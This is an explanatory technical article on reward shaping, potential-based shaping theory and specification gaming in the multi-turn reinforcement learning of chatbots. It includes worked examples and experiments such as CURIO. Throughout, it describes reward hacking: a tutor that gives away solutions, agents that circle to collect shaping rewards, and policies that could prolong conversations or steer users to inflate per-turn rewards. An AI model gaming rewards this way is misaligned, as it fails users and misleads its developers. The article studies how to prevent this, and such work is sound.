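# Reward shaping and specification gaming in the reinforcement learning fine-tuning of chatbots

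## How chatbots are trained by reinforcement learning, and why extra rewards are added

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Chatbot developers use it late in training, after the language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to imitate good answers to sample requests. Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes the model toward replies that score well.

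In a long conversation, the score that matters tends to come at the end, based for example on whether a student can solve the problem or a customer has bought something. That single score gives little information about which earlier replies led to it, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way. These can speed up learning, but a chatbot can sometimes collect more of them by prolonging the conversation or repeating a rewarded behavior than by doing its job.

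### The conversation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next. In a conversation, the state is the transcript so far and the action is the chatbot's next reply. Adding that reply and the user's response to the transcript gives the next state. The language model being trained is the policy, the rule that picks a reply given a transcript. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) describes dialogue in these terms, as does *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina et al., 2025), in which the chatbot is a mathematics tutor.

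Much of the practice of training language models comes from a simpler case than conversation, in which the model writes one answer and stops. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an action in this case as a single token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state as certain, because it is the text so far plus that token. In a conversation, the model doesn't control what the user writes, and the same reply can draw different responses.

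Training needs many conversations, so a second language model commonly plays the user. In the tutoring work, the tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, and a fixed copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the student. The researchers chose problems that the student model could solve on its own between 1 and 60 percent of the time, so that tutoring had room to help.

The policy's goal is a high return, the sum of all rewards in one conversation:

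G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first reply, r₂ is the reward after the second, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training of language models sets γ to 1, so a terminal reward, given once at the end, is worth the same after fifty replies as after five. With γ at 0.9, a terminal reward of 1 would be worth 0.66 after five replies and less than 0.01 after fifty. The usual return therefore does not itself discourage long conversations. This does little harm when the only reward is terminal, but it does considerably more when rewards are given every turn.

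### Where the terminal reward comes from

Some tasks allow a direct check of the chatbot's success. After each tutoring dialogue, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues sampled several final answers from a simulated student and used the fraction that were correct as the reward. They subtracted a penalty if any of several language-model judges found that the tutor had given away the solution or taught badly in some other way.

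Where no such check exists, developers train a reward model, a model that scores text the way people would. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, described the standard method. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to score the preferred response in each pair higher. OpenAI then trained the policy using those scores as rewards. Each episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one score.

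Shani and colleagues extended the idea to whole conversations by comparing two complete dialogues instead of two single replies. They argue that people can't judge a reply well until they see what it leads to. A direct answer usually looks better than a request for more details, but if the chatbot lacks the information to answer well, asking may be the better choice, and a rater would have to see the user's response to know.

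A reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy trained against it for long enough will find replies that the reward model overrates. InstructGPT's developers therefore added a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is usually called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each token, the penalty is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting model. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.4, the penalty is β times ln 4, or about 1.4β. The penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is probably still reliable, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

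### How a score changes the policy

Two algorithms dominate, and the main difference here is how they estimate the expected return. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the return from any point in the text. PPO makes the policy's actions more likely when the actual return exceeds the prediction and less likely when it falls short. It also limits the size of each adjustment.

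*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a critic. Instead, the policy makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the group's average score serves as the expected score. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the attempt is assigned that advantage. Both algorithms reinforce a reply if its conversation scored higher than expected.

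### Ten turns and one number

Suppose a student has to solve this problem: a shop cuts a price by 20 percent, then raises the new price by 20 percent, and ends at 96. What was the original price? The student first answers 96, thinking that the two changes cancel, but the correct answer is 100. The student and tutor then take turns until the dialogue ends with the tutor's fifth reply, at turn ten. The numbers below are invented, and the chance of a correct answer before the tutor's first reply is 0.10.

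| Tutor's reply | Student's chance of a correct answer afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 2: asks the student to reread the problem | 0.10 | 0 |
| Turn 4: suggests trying both changes on a price of 50 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| Turn 6: wrongly advises adding 4 percent to 96 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Turn 8: asks what fraction of 50 is left | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Turn 10: asks which number, times 0.96, gives 96 | 0.75 | +0.15 |

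With only a terminal reward, the training algorithm receives just the number 0.75 from the table. In the set-up of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, GRPO compares eight dialogues about the same problem and gives all the tutor's replies in a dialogue the same advantage. If the eight scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.25, every reply in this dialogue gets an advantage of +1. Training therefore makes the wrong advice at turn 6 more likely, along with the good suggestion at turn 4.

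This averages out over many dialogues, since wrong advice will turn up more often in those that end badly. Longer conversations require more dialogues. It is worse when the problem is so hard that all eight dialogues score zero, because every score then equals the average, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

A single final reward can't identify which turn helped or hurt, and researchers working on quite different chatbots give this as their reason for wanting more feedback. *EIBench* (2026) makes the point about managing a user's emotions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) makes it about medical questioning, where a model may ask several questions before deciding, only one of which changes the decision.

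*MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support dialogue, explains why it is impractical to fix this by running GRPO's comparison separately at each turn. The eight conversations diverge after the first reply, so no two are in the same state at later turns. A fair comparison would require branching every conversation into eight at each turn, which produces 32,768 dialogues after only five replies. A critic avoids the branching, but its errors can build up over a long conversation.

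A per-turn reward supplies the missing information. If the trainer sets the reward for each exchange equal to the resulting change in the student's chance of success, the rewards are the values in the last column of the table: 0 for the request to reread, +0.30 for the suggestion at turn 4, and −0.10 for the bad advice.

Few developers use such a resource-intensive measure of progress. The sales chatbot in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) gets per-turn rewards from fixed rules about repetition, length, and style and tone, plus a reward for the whole session. The clinical work calculates how much information each request gained. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the chatbot for improving its estimate of the user's type.

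### Whether more frequent rewards help

Extra rewards often help, though less reliably than the argument above might suggest. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied how often a seven-billion-parameter model received rewards in a text-based adventure game, where success is delayed as it is in conversation. Rewards came about every ten steps, every three steps, or nearly every step. When trained with PPO, the model scored 0.41, 0.29 and 0.58 respectively, and 0.29 was no better than its score before training. With RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares attempts with one another, it scored 0.35, 0.55 and 0.55.

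*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) complicates the case for per-turn credit. The researchers trained multi-turn agents with either a pass-or-fail reward or a graded one that gave partial credit, using five random seeds for each. Pass-or-fail training made the agent worse in four of the five runs, while the graded reward, spread evenly over the conversation, improved it in four. A version with only three grades kept 96 percent of the advantage over pass-or-fail. But when the researchers moved the same credit onto the turns where progress had occurred, the agent did worse in every run than it had with the even spread.

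The paper attributes the gain to having some signal in groups where every attempt would otherwise fail, as when all eight dialogues score zero. If that holds more widely, developers can get some of the benefit they seek from per-turn rewards by using a more finely graded final score, which gives the policy fewer things to exploit. However, the experiment redistributed a final score and didn't add separately measured rewards like those in the tutoring example, so it doesn't show whether those are worth adding.

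### Two uses of the term "reward shaping"

The literature on language models uses "reward shaping" for two operations. The rest of this discussion concerns the older meaning, which is adding rewards to the original one to make learning easier. If R is the original reward and F is the addition, the policy trains on R + F. For example, a chatbot might receive a reward for each turn in addition to one at the end of the conversation.

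Other papers use the term "reward shaping" for rescaling a reward model's score R to f(R), for some function f, before training the policy on it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference response and pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Very high scores then produce hardly more reward than fairly high ones, so training pushes the policy less toward responses that the reward model wildly overrates. In their main experiment, the model trained on raw scores won 0.1 percent of comparisons with its own starting point on a standard test that corrects for response length, while the model trained with the sigmoid won 70.8 percent.

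Rescaling is meant to compensate for flaws in the reward model. It adds no rewards during the conversation and doesn't help determine which turn deserved credit. Whether "reward shaping" reduces reward hacking depends on which operation is meant, because adding rewards can easily increase reward hacking.

### A gamed shaping term and a wrong objective

Specification gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, means scoring highly on the reward as written while failing to achieve its purpose. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student copying someone else's homework to get the right answers. They also distinguish two sources of the problem that are easy to confuse.

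A shaping term can make some other behaviour earn more reward than the intended one, even when the original reward is sound. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent that earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can change the best policy in this way unless it is potential-based, meaning that each added reward is the difference between two values of a single function of the state.

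The other source is the original reward. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues set the penalty for bad teaching to zero and rewarded their tutor only for the student's success after the dialogue, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5 percent of test dialogues. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it preserves the best policy for the original reward, and a tutor that gives away solutions scores very well on that reward.

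Recording the original reward separately from the shaping term usually shows whether the policy is gaming the shaping term or the objective itself is wrong. If the policy is gaming the shaping term, the total from that term rises while the original reward stalls or falls. If the objective is wrong, both rise, and the failure shows up only on an outside measure, such as a count of solutions given away. Both *EIBench* and the clinical paper keep their per-turn credit out of the final evaluation, which makes it possible to detect gaming of the shaping term.

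Yang and colleagues warn that every shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. Their list of shaping terms includes rewards for length, format and style, but these may not all be shaping in the strict sense. Whether a reward counts as shaping depends on what the developer wants. If a company penalises repetition in its sales chatbot only because repetition tends to lose sales, the penalty is a means to an end, and a policy that avoids repetition but sells less has gamed it. If the company wants unrepetitive messages even if that loses some sales, the penalty is part of the objective, and the same policy may be doing what the company asked for.

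## What the mathematics guarantees, and what it does not

The standard example of a gamed shaping term comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal and not punished for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

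*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes their account and reproduces the mistake in a short corridor. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives +100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every step to the right. A step right now gives +2 and a step left still gives −1, so stepping right and back again gives +1. An agent that paces back and forth forever therefore collects more reward than one that walks to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step to the left, the round trip gives −2, the same as under the original rewards.

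### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that the same policies are optimal with and without this addition. This holds even if Φ is a poor measure of progress.

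The proof needs only addition. Take a conversation of n exchanges that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. With discounting, the added rewards sum to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) with a plus sign, and the second contributes the same quantity with a minus sign. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way, which mathematicians call telescoping, and the sum is:

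γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the process continues indefinitely, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the initial state. Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and preserves their ranking. This result is stronger than the theorem, which covers only optimal policies. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

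Ng and colleagues also proved a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. For any shaping reward that isn't a difference of potentials, there is some environment in which that reward makes the wrong policy optimal. The reward may still be harmless in the developer's actual environment. For example, if every conversation lasts exactly ten exchanges, a flat bonus of 1 per exchange adds 10 to the return of every policy and doesn't change which policy is optimal. The same bonus does harm if the policy can influence when the conversation ends.

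A later paper, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. So if a chatbot's per-turn reward isn't potential-based, that is a reason to check whether the policy could exploit it, but not proof that it can.

### Potentials over beliefs

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the state. A chatbot observes the transcript but not the type of user, such as whether a student prefers lectures or hands-on activities. A task with such hidden information is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, and updates it as evidence comes in.

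Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, defined the potential Φ on beliefs instead of states. When the belief moves from b to b′, the agent receives an extra reward of γΦ(b′) − Φ(b). One potential they suggest is certainty, which is lowest when the belief is spread evenly and highest when it rests on a single possibility. They state that optimising the shaped reward still optimises the original one, but in their two-page abstract they defer the proof to later work, which appeared as *Potential-based reward shaping for finite horizon online POMDP planning*.

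Eck and colleagues tested an agent that planned a few steps ahead rather than learning. It had to inspect rocks of unknown quality, collect the good ones and leave the grid. Leaving earned a guaranteed 10 points, so an agent with a short horizon tended to leave too early. When they used a potential that favoured being sure about the rocks before leaving, the agent collected much more of the original reward. A chatbot makes a similar mistake when it gives advice before finding out what the user needs.

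The invariance holds for conversations because the user model computes its belief from the transcript. A potential defined on the belief is therefore also a function of the transcript, and the sum telescopes as before, even if the user model is inaccurate. Wan and colleagues cite the result of Eck and colleagues as the basis for their personalisation rewards, but two of Wan and colleagues' potentials use the probability that the user model assigns to the user's true type, which isn't part of the belief. The argument still works if the state includes the type, because the type is fixed before the conversation starts and the policy can't change it.

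### Paying for a level and paying for a change

Suppose there are two equally common types of user, and the user model initially gives each a probability of 0.5. The user mentions a preference in the first exchange, and the user model then gives the true type a probability of 0.9 for the rest of the conversation. The discount factor is 1.

A reward for accuracy above chance gives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 after every exchange, which adds up to 2.0 over five exchanges and 4.0 over ten. A differential reward equals the change in accuracy, so it gives 0.4 after the first exchange and nothing afterwards, for a total of 0.4 at either length. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same contrast for control problems, where a direct reward gives the current value of some quantity at each step and a potential-based reward gives its improvement.

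Wan and colleagues tested both forms, among others, and in their teaching dialogues they multiplied such rewards by 9 before adding them to the original reward. At that weight, five idle exchanges, in which the chatbot neither learns anything about the user nor helps, earn 5 × 9 × 0.4 = 18 under the level reward and nothing under the differential reward. If the terminal reward runs from 0 to 1, one idle exchange earns 3.6 under the level reward, more than the whole difference in terminal reward between the best conversation and the worst.

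A smaller weight postpones the problem. At a weight of 0.1, an idle exchange earns 0.04, so 25 of them make up for losing a terminal reward of 1. The safe weight therefore depends on how long the conversation can run. Discounting helps only partly, because longer conversations still earn more. With γ at 0.9, the unweighted level reward totals 1.64 over five exchanges and 2.61 over ten.

The level reward can also favor shorter conversations. If the user model gives the true type a probability of only 0.3, the reward is −0.2 per exchange, so the policy does best by ending the conversation quickly. The developer probably wants the conversation to continue when the chatbot has misjudged the user.

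### What happens when the conversation ends

The proof above eliminated the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) by assuming that the process runs forever. Conversations end, and γ is usually 1, so the term remains. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change which policy is best. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is zero, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for choosing the first state and 1,000γ for choosing the second, so the second yields more whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

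His remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends, even if it ends because it reached a step limit. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it. Setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, as Grześ had proposed in earlier work, doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves over the potential of the second-to-last state in place of the last one.

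In a chatbot, the leftover term is a bonus for how the conversation ends. Suppose one conversation earns a terminal reward of 0.8 without revealing anything about the user, and another earns 0.6 but leaves the user model 90 percent sure of the true type. With the differential reward at a weight of 9, the totals are 0.8 and 0.6 + 3.6 = 4.2, so training favors the second conversation. If the trainer sets the final potential to zero, the second conversation loses 3.6 at its last exchange and the totals return to 0.8 and 0.6. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses potentials that are zero at both ends, which leaves each conversation's total reward unchanged.

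The definitions in the paper by Wan and colleagues contain no such deduction, so their differential rewards change the objective by adding a bonus for knowing the user at the end of the conversation. With two user types, accuracy can exceed chance by at most 0.5, so the bonus is at most 4.5 for a weight of 9. A longer conversation increases the bonus only if the additional exchanges make the user model more accurate.

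Because of the leftover bonus, it also matters whether the reward is grounded, meaning that it checks the user model's guess against the user's true type. If the potential measures only certainty, the bonus goes to conversations that end with a confident user model, even if the model is wrong. A policy can earn this bonus by steering the user into sounding like one particular type. Setting the final potential to zero removes both the bonus and the incentive to steer the user this way.

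An agent in the corridor can return to a square it has left, but a transcript only grows, so a chatbot never visits the same state twice. A developer can therefore write any per-turn reward as a difference of potentials by defining the potential of a transcript as the total of the per-turn rewards so far. The level reward of 0.4 per exchange, for example, is the change in a potential equal to 0.4 times the number of exchanges. The algebra of the theorem still applies, but the leftover term is the entire bonus, 2.0 after five exchanges and 4.0 after ten.

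For chatbots, then, a reward that is a difference of potentials must also have a potential that is zero at the end of the conversation or, failing that, stays below a limit that doesn't rise with the conversation's length. Unlike accuracy and certainty, a running count of questions asked or compliments given has no such limit.

### Leaving out the discount factor

Wan and colleagues state the theorem with the discount factor, as γΦ(b′) − Φ(b), but list their differential rewards without it, as plain differences. When γ is 1, as in nearly all training of language models, there is no distinction. When γ is below 1, the plain difference can be split into two parts:

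Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The term in square brackets is the correct shaping reward. The remaining term is the potential after each exchange multiplied by 1 − γ, so leaving out the discount factor brings back a small version of the level reward.

The effect is clearest when the trainer has handled the end of the conversation correctly by setting the final potential to zero. In the example with two user types, let γ be 0.9. The correct form adds nothing to the return, however long the conversation. The plain difference adds 0.4 to the reward after the first exchange and subtracts 0.4 after the last, but the subtraction is discounted. Over five exchanges it counts for 0.26, leaving a net gain of 0.14, and over ten it counts for 0.15, leaving 0.25. The plain difference therefore rewards the policy for prolonging the conversation.

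This extra reward stays below 0.4 however long the conversation lasts, because the level rewards shrink with the discount and add up to no more than the highest value of the potential. Dropping the discount factor is therefore a real but limited mistake. At a weight of 9, five more exchanges add about 1 to the total reward, compared with 18 under the undiscounted level reward.

### Information gain

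Wan and colleagues also consider information gain as a reward. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one, and it measures how much an exchange changes the user model. If p is the old belief and q the new one, the reward is the sum of q log(q/p) over user types. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Information gain is never negative, so the policy is never penalized for an exchange that makes the user model worse. The bicycle reward also had no penalty for moving the wrong way. Whether the policy can exploit the missing penalty depends on how the user model is updated.

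Suppose first that the beliefs are exactly Bayesian, which means that the user model knows how common each type is and how likely each type is to give each response. Such a belief can't be expected to move in any particular direction. If it gives a type a probability of 0.9 now, then the average of its possible values after the next exchange, weighted by how likely each is, must also be 0.9. Otherwise the user model could have revised the belief already. Write H for entropy, which measures how uncertain a belief is. The expected information gain is:

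E[Σ q log(q/p)] = −E[H(q)] − Σ E[q] log p = H(p) − E[H(q)]

The last step uses the fact that E[q] equals p. The expected reward for each exchange therefore equals the expected fall in entropy. These falls telescope, so the expected total over a conversation is the entropy at the start minus the expected entropy at the end. With two equally common types, this total can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the conversation lasts.

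A language model prompted to guess the user's type is not an exact Bayesian. It may react too strongly to the latest message and swing from 0.9 for one type to 0.9 for the other. The information gain for one such swing is:

0.9 log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.9) = 0.8 log 9 ≈ 1.76 nats

The swing back earns another 1.76. An exact Bayesian that assigns a probability of 0.1 to a type can jump to 0.9 or more at most one time in nine, because its updated probabilities must average 0.1. A miscalibrated user model might swing this far after every message, and a policy could cause the swings by asking leading questions that point first to one type and then to the other.

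The table compares the rewards for two beliefs that reach 0.9. One stays there, and the other then swings between 0.9 and 0.1 for the remaining nine exchanges. All figures are unweighted, with γ = 1 and no deduction at the end. Certainty here means log 2 minus the entropy.

| Per-turn reward | Steady, 5 exchanges | Steady, 10 exchanges | Swinging, 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above chance | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
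| Change in accuracy | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Certainty | 1.84 | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| Change in certainty | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Information gain | 0.37 | 0.37 | 16.2 |

When the user model's belief is steady, rewarding information gain looks as safe as rewarding the fall in entropy, so a developer who tests only with well-behaved conversations won't notice the difference. Rewarding the fall in entropy is a simple safeguard. The expected reward is the same if the user model updates by exact Bayesian inference, and if the model is erratic, belief changes that end where they began add up to zero reward.

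### What training algorithms do to the guarantee

The theorem is about expected returns, but the algorithms that train language models modify returns before using them. We can tell from the telescoped sum alone which modifications are safe. Below, γ is 1 and the final potential is zero unless stated otherwise.

The guarantee still holds with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same −Φ(s₀) and leaves its drift unchanged, so the combined objective of reward and penalty also shifts by a constant. Its best policy, which is usually not the best policy for the reward alone, therefore stays the same. But the penalty offers little protection against a level reward, because the policy can reply in idle exchanges just as the starting model would, and those replies add nothing to the drift.

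Group-relative advantages also preserve the guarantee, but in their standard form they remove the benefit of shaping. All the conversations in a GRPO group start from the same prompt, so shaping changes their total rewards by the same amount, Φ(s₀). The group's mean shifts by that amount and its standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages don't change. If the trainer doesn't set the final potential to zero, the advantages do change, but only because of the bonus for the final state. A differential reward can therefore affect this version of GRPO only by changing the objective, and any improvement is not due to better credit for individual turns.

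Level rewards badly distort the same comparison. In the example above, at a weight of 9, a conversation that is five exchanges longer scores 18 points more. The terminal reward can contribute at most 1 point, so the ranking within the group depends mostly on length.

Shaping can help only if the algorithm scores each reply by the rewards that come after it. With shaping, those rewards add up to the original rewards minus the potential just before the reply. Since the choice of reply can't affect that potential, subtracting it changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. In PPO, the critic also has to learn predictions that are lower by the same potential. With a perfect critic, the lower predictions would cancel the subtraction, and shaping would again have no effect.

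Potential-based shaping helps because critics are imperfect, especially early in training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves an exact form of this for several reinforcement learning algorithms. A learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates are based on the potential, so shaping in effect provides a first guess at how promising each state is.

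Normalising the rewards separately at each turn breaks the guarantee, because potentials cancel only if a rise and the later fall count equally. Suppose accuracy rises by 0.4 at a turn where rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, then falls by 0.4 at a turn where the standard deviation is 0.4. After division, the rise counts for 4 and the fall for −1, so the model earns a net reward of 3 even though accuracy ends where it started. Dividing every reward by the same fixed number is harmless. Subtracting a separate mean for each turn causes a different problem when conversations vary in length, because only those that reach turn eight, for example, have that turn's mean subtracted.

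Clipping negative differential rewards to zero has a similar effect. A trainer might do this to avoid punishing a chatbot for a confusing answer from the user. The chatbot then receives a reward of 0.4 when the user model's accuracy rises by 0.4, but no penalty when it falls by the same amount. As with the bicycle reward, a policy that can make the accuracy go up and down receives 0.4 for each rise.

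### Limits of the theorem

Everything so far takes the original reward as given. If that reward is wrong, as it was for the tutor that gave away solutions, no choice of potential will repair it.

The theorem also describes the best policy, which a real training run may never find. According to Brown University's lecture slides on shaping (2024), a terrible shaping function can slow learning and waste exploration on useless states, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy doesn't change. That is more reassuring for a small problem, where the agent can try every state many times, than for a chatbot. A training run for a language model starts from one particular model and covers a tiny fraction of possible conversations. Shaping influences which conversations it covers, so it can affect the policy the developer ends up with.

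For example, a chatbot that receives 3.6 for identifying the user's type in the first exchange and loses 3.6 at the end has no net incentive to ask about it. But the gain comes right after the question and the deduction many replies later, so an inaccurate critic may not connect the deduction to the question. The policy could then learn to open every conversation with a questionnaire and still do so when training stops. Further training should in principle correct this, but the theorem does not establish how much is needed.

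How well shaping works in a limited run depends on the choice of potential. Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a state is its optimal value, the expected return from there under the best policy. The reward for each reply would then reflect its full effect immediately, leaving nothing to learn about distant consequences. Computing that value is as hard as solving the original problem, so designers approximate it. In one grid experiment by Ng and colleagues, moves succeeded 80 percent of the time, and the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a tutor, the potential would be an estimate of the student's eventual chance of success, which is much harder to get right than a distance on a grid.

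### When a proxy can be gamed at all

Shaping is a special case of training a policy on one reward, the proxy, when the developer cares about another, the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is safe. It calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, a change of policy that increases the proxy reward cannot decrease the true reward.

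Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking and at worst treats two unequal outcomes as equal. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. So leaving things out of a reward can be safe in one case and unsafe in a very similar one.

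"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same score. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and each reward's weights form a vector. Unless the two vectors point in the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because these sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

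Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero preserves the ranking of all policies, so the shaped and original rewards are unhackable. By the theorem, any addition that changes the ranking, even slightly, makes the two rewards hackable over the set of all policies, unless one of them scores every policy the same. This includes the bounded bonus left over when the trainer ignores the end of the conversation. A language model can represent only some of the possible policies, however many parameters it has, so the theorem doesn't prove that a given model can represent two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. But it does mean developers shouldn't assume that no such pair is available to the model.

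Skalse and colleagues proved that, when the policies form a finite list, any reward has another that is unhackable with it and is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies not all lie on one line when each is represented by how often it takes each action in each state. This correction matters little in practice. The result itself also matters little for chatbots, because training adjusts probabilities continuously and doesn't choose from a list.

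Skalse and colleagues think their definition of hackability may be too strict. It counts a pair of policies even if training would never reach either of them. It is also symmetric, so a proxy counts as hackable if it undervalues some excellent but improbable behaviour. Their example is a dishwashing agent that solves climate change, which a proxy for dishwashing can safely undervalue. They stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, and they cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

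*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers can measure. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. For a chatbot, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning. Suppose that model earns a terminal reward of 0.8 in five exchanges. If training on a level reward produces a policy that earns 0.7 in ten, the new policy is reward hacking. If the new policy takes ten exchanges and still earns 0.8, it isn't reward hacking unless the true reward also counts the user's time.

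## Experiments on personalisation with simulated users

The difference between rewarding a level and rewarding a change is simple arithmetic, but a language model won't necessarily learn to exploit it. Wan and colleagues trained chatbots on both kinds of reward and compared the results. They call their method CURIO (Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective) and presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. An intrinsic reward is one that a system receives for learning something rather than for succeeding at its task.

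### Four models in one training loop

CURIO uses four language models during training. The policy is the chatbot being trained, and a second, fixed model simulates the user. A reward model reads the finished conversation and gives the terminal reward. The fourth, called the user model, reads the transcript after every exchange and assigns a probability to each type of user. Developers can train a user model or prompt an existing language model instead.

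The simulated user has one type throughout the conversation, which is hidden from the policy. The trainer has access to the type and can compare it with the user model's prediction.

Wan and colleagues give two reasons for adding a reward at each exchange. First, a single score at the end gives little information about which early question was useful, which is a familiar problem. Second, some types of user are more common than others in the training data. A policy that treats everybody as a member of the largest group already earns a fairly high reward, so it may never try the questions that would let it serve other users.

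### The six rewards

The paper compares six ways of turning the user model's probabilities into a reward. In the table, b and b′ are the beliefs before and after an exchange, u* is the user's true type, K is the number of types, and H is entropy. A grounded reward checks the user model's guess against the true type.

| Reward | Formula | Grounded | Difference of potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | b′(u*) − 1/K | Yes | No |
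| Differential accuracy | b′(u*) − b(u*) | Yes | Yes |
| Differential log accuracy | log b′(u*) − log b(u*) | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy | log K − H(b′) | No | No |
| Differential entropy | H(b) − H(b′) | No | Yes |
| Information gain | Σ b′ log(b′/b) | No | No |

The first version of the paper printed differential entropy with the wrong sign. This would have rewarded the chatbot for becoming less certain and contradicted the paper's potential function. The table uses the corrected form.

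Taking the logarithm changes the size of the penalty for a mistake. Suppose there are two types and the user model initially assigns each a probability of 0.5. If the probability of the true type rises to 0.9, the reward is 0.4 under differential accuracy and 0.59 under differential log accuracy. If it falls to 0.1, the rewards are −0.4 and −1.61 respectively. The penalty for a confident wrong guess is therefore equal to the reward for a confident correct one under differential accuracy, but nearly three times as large under differential log accuracy.

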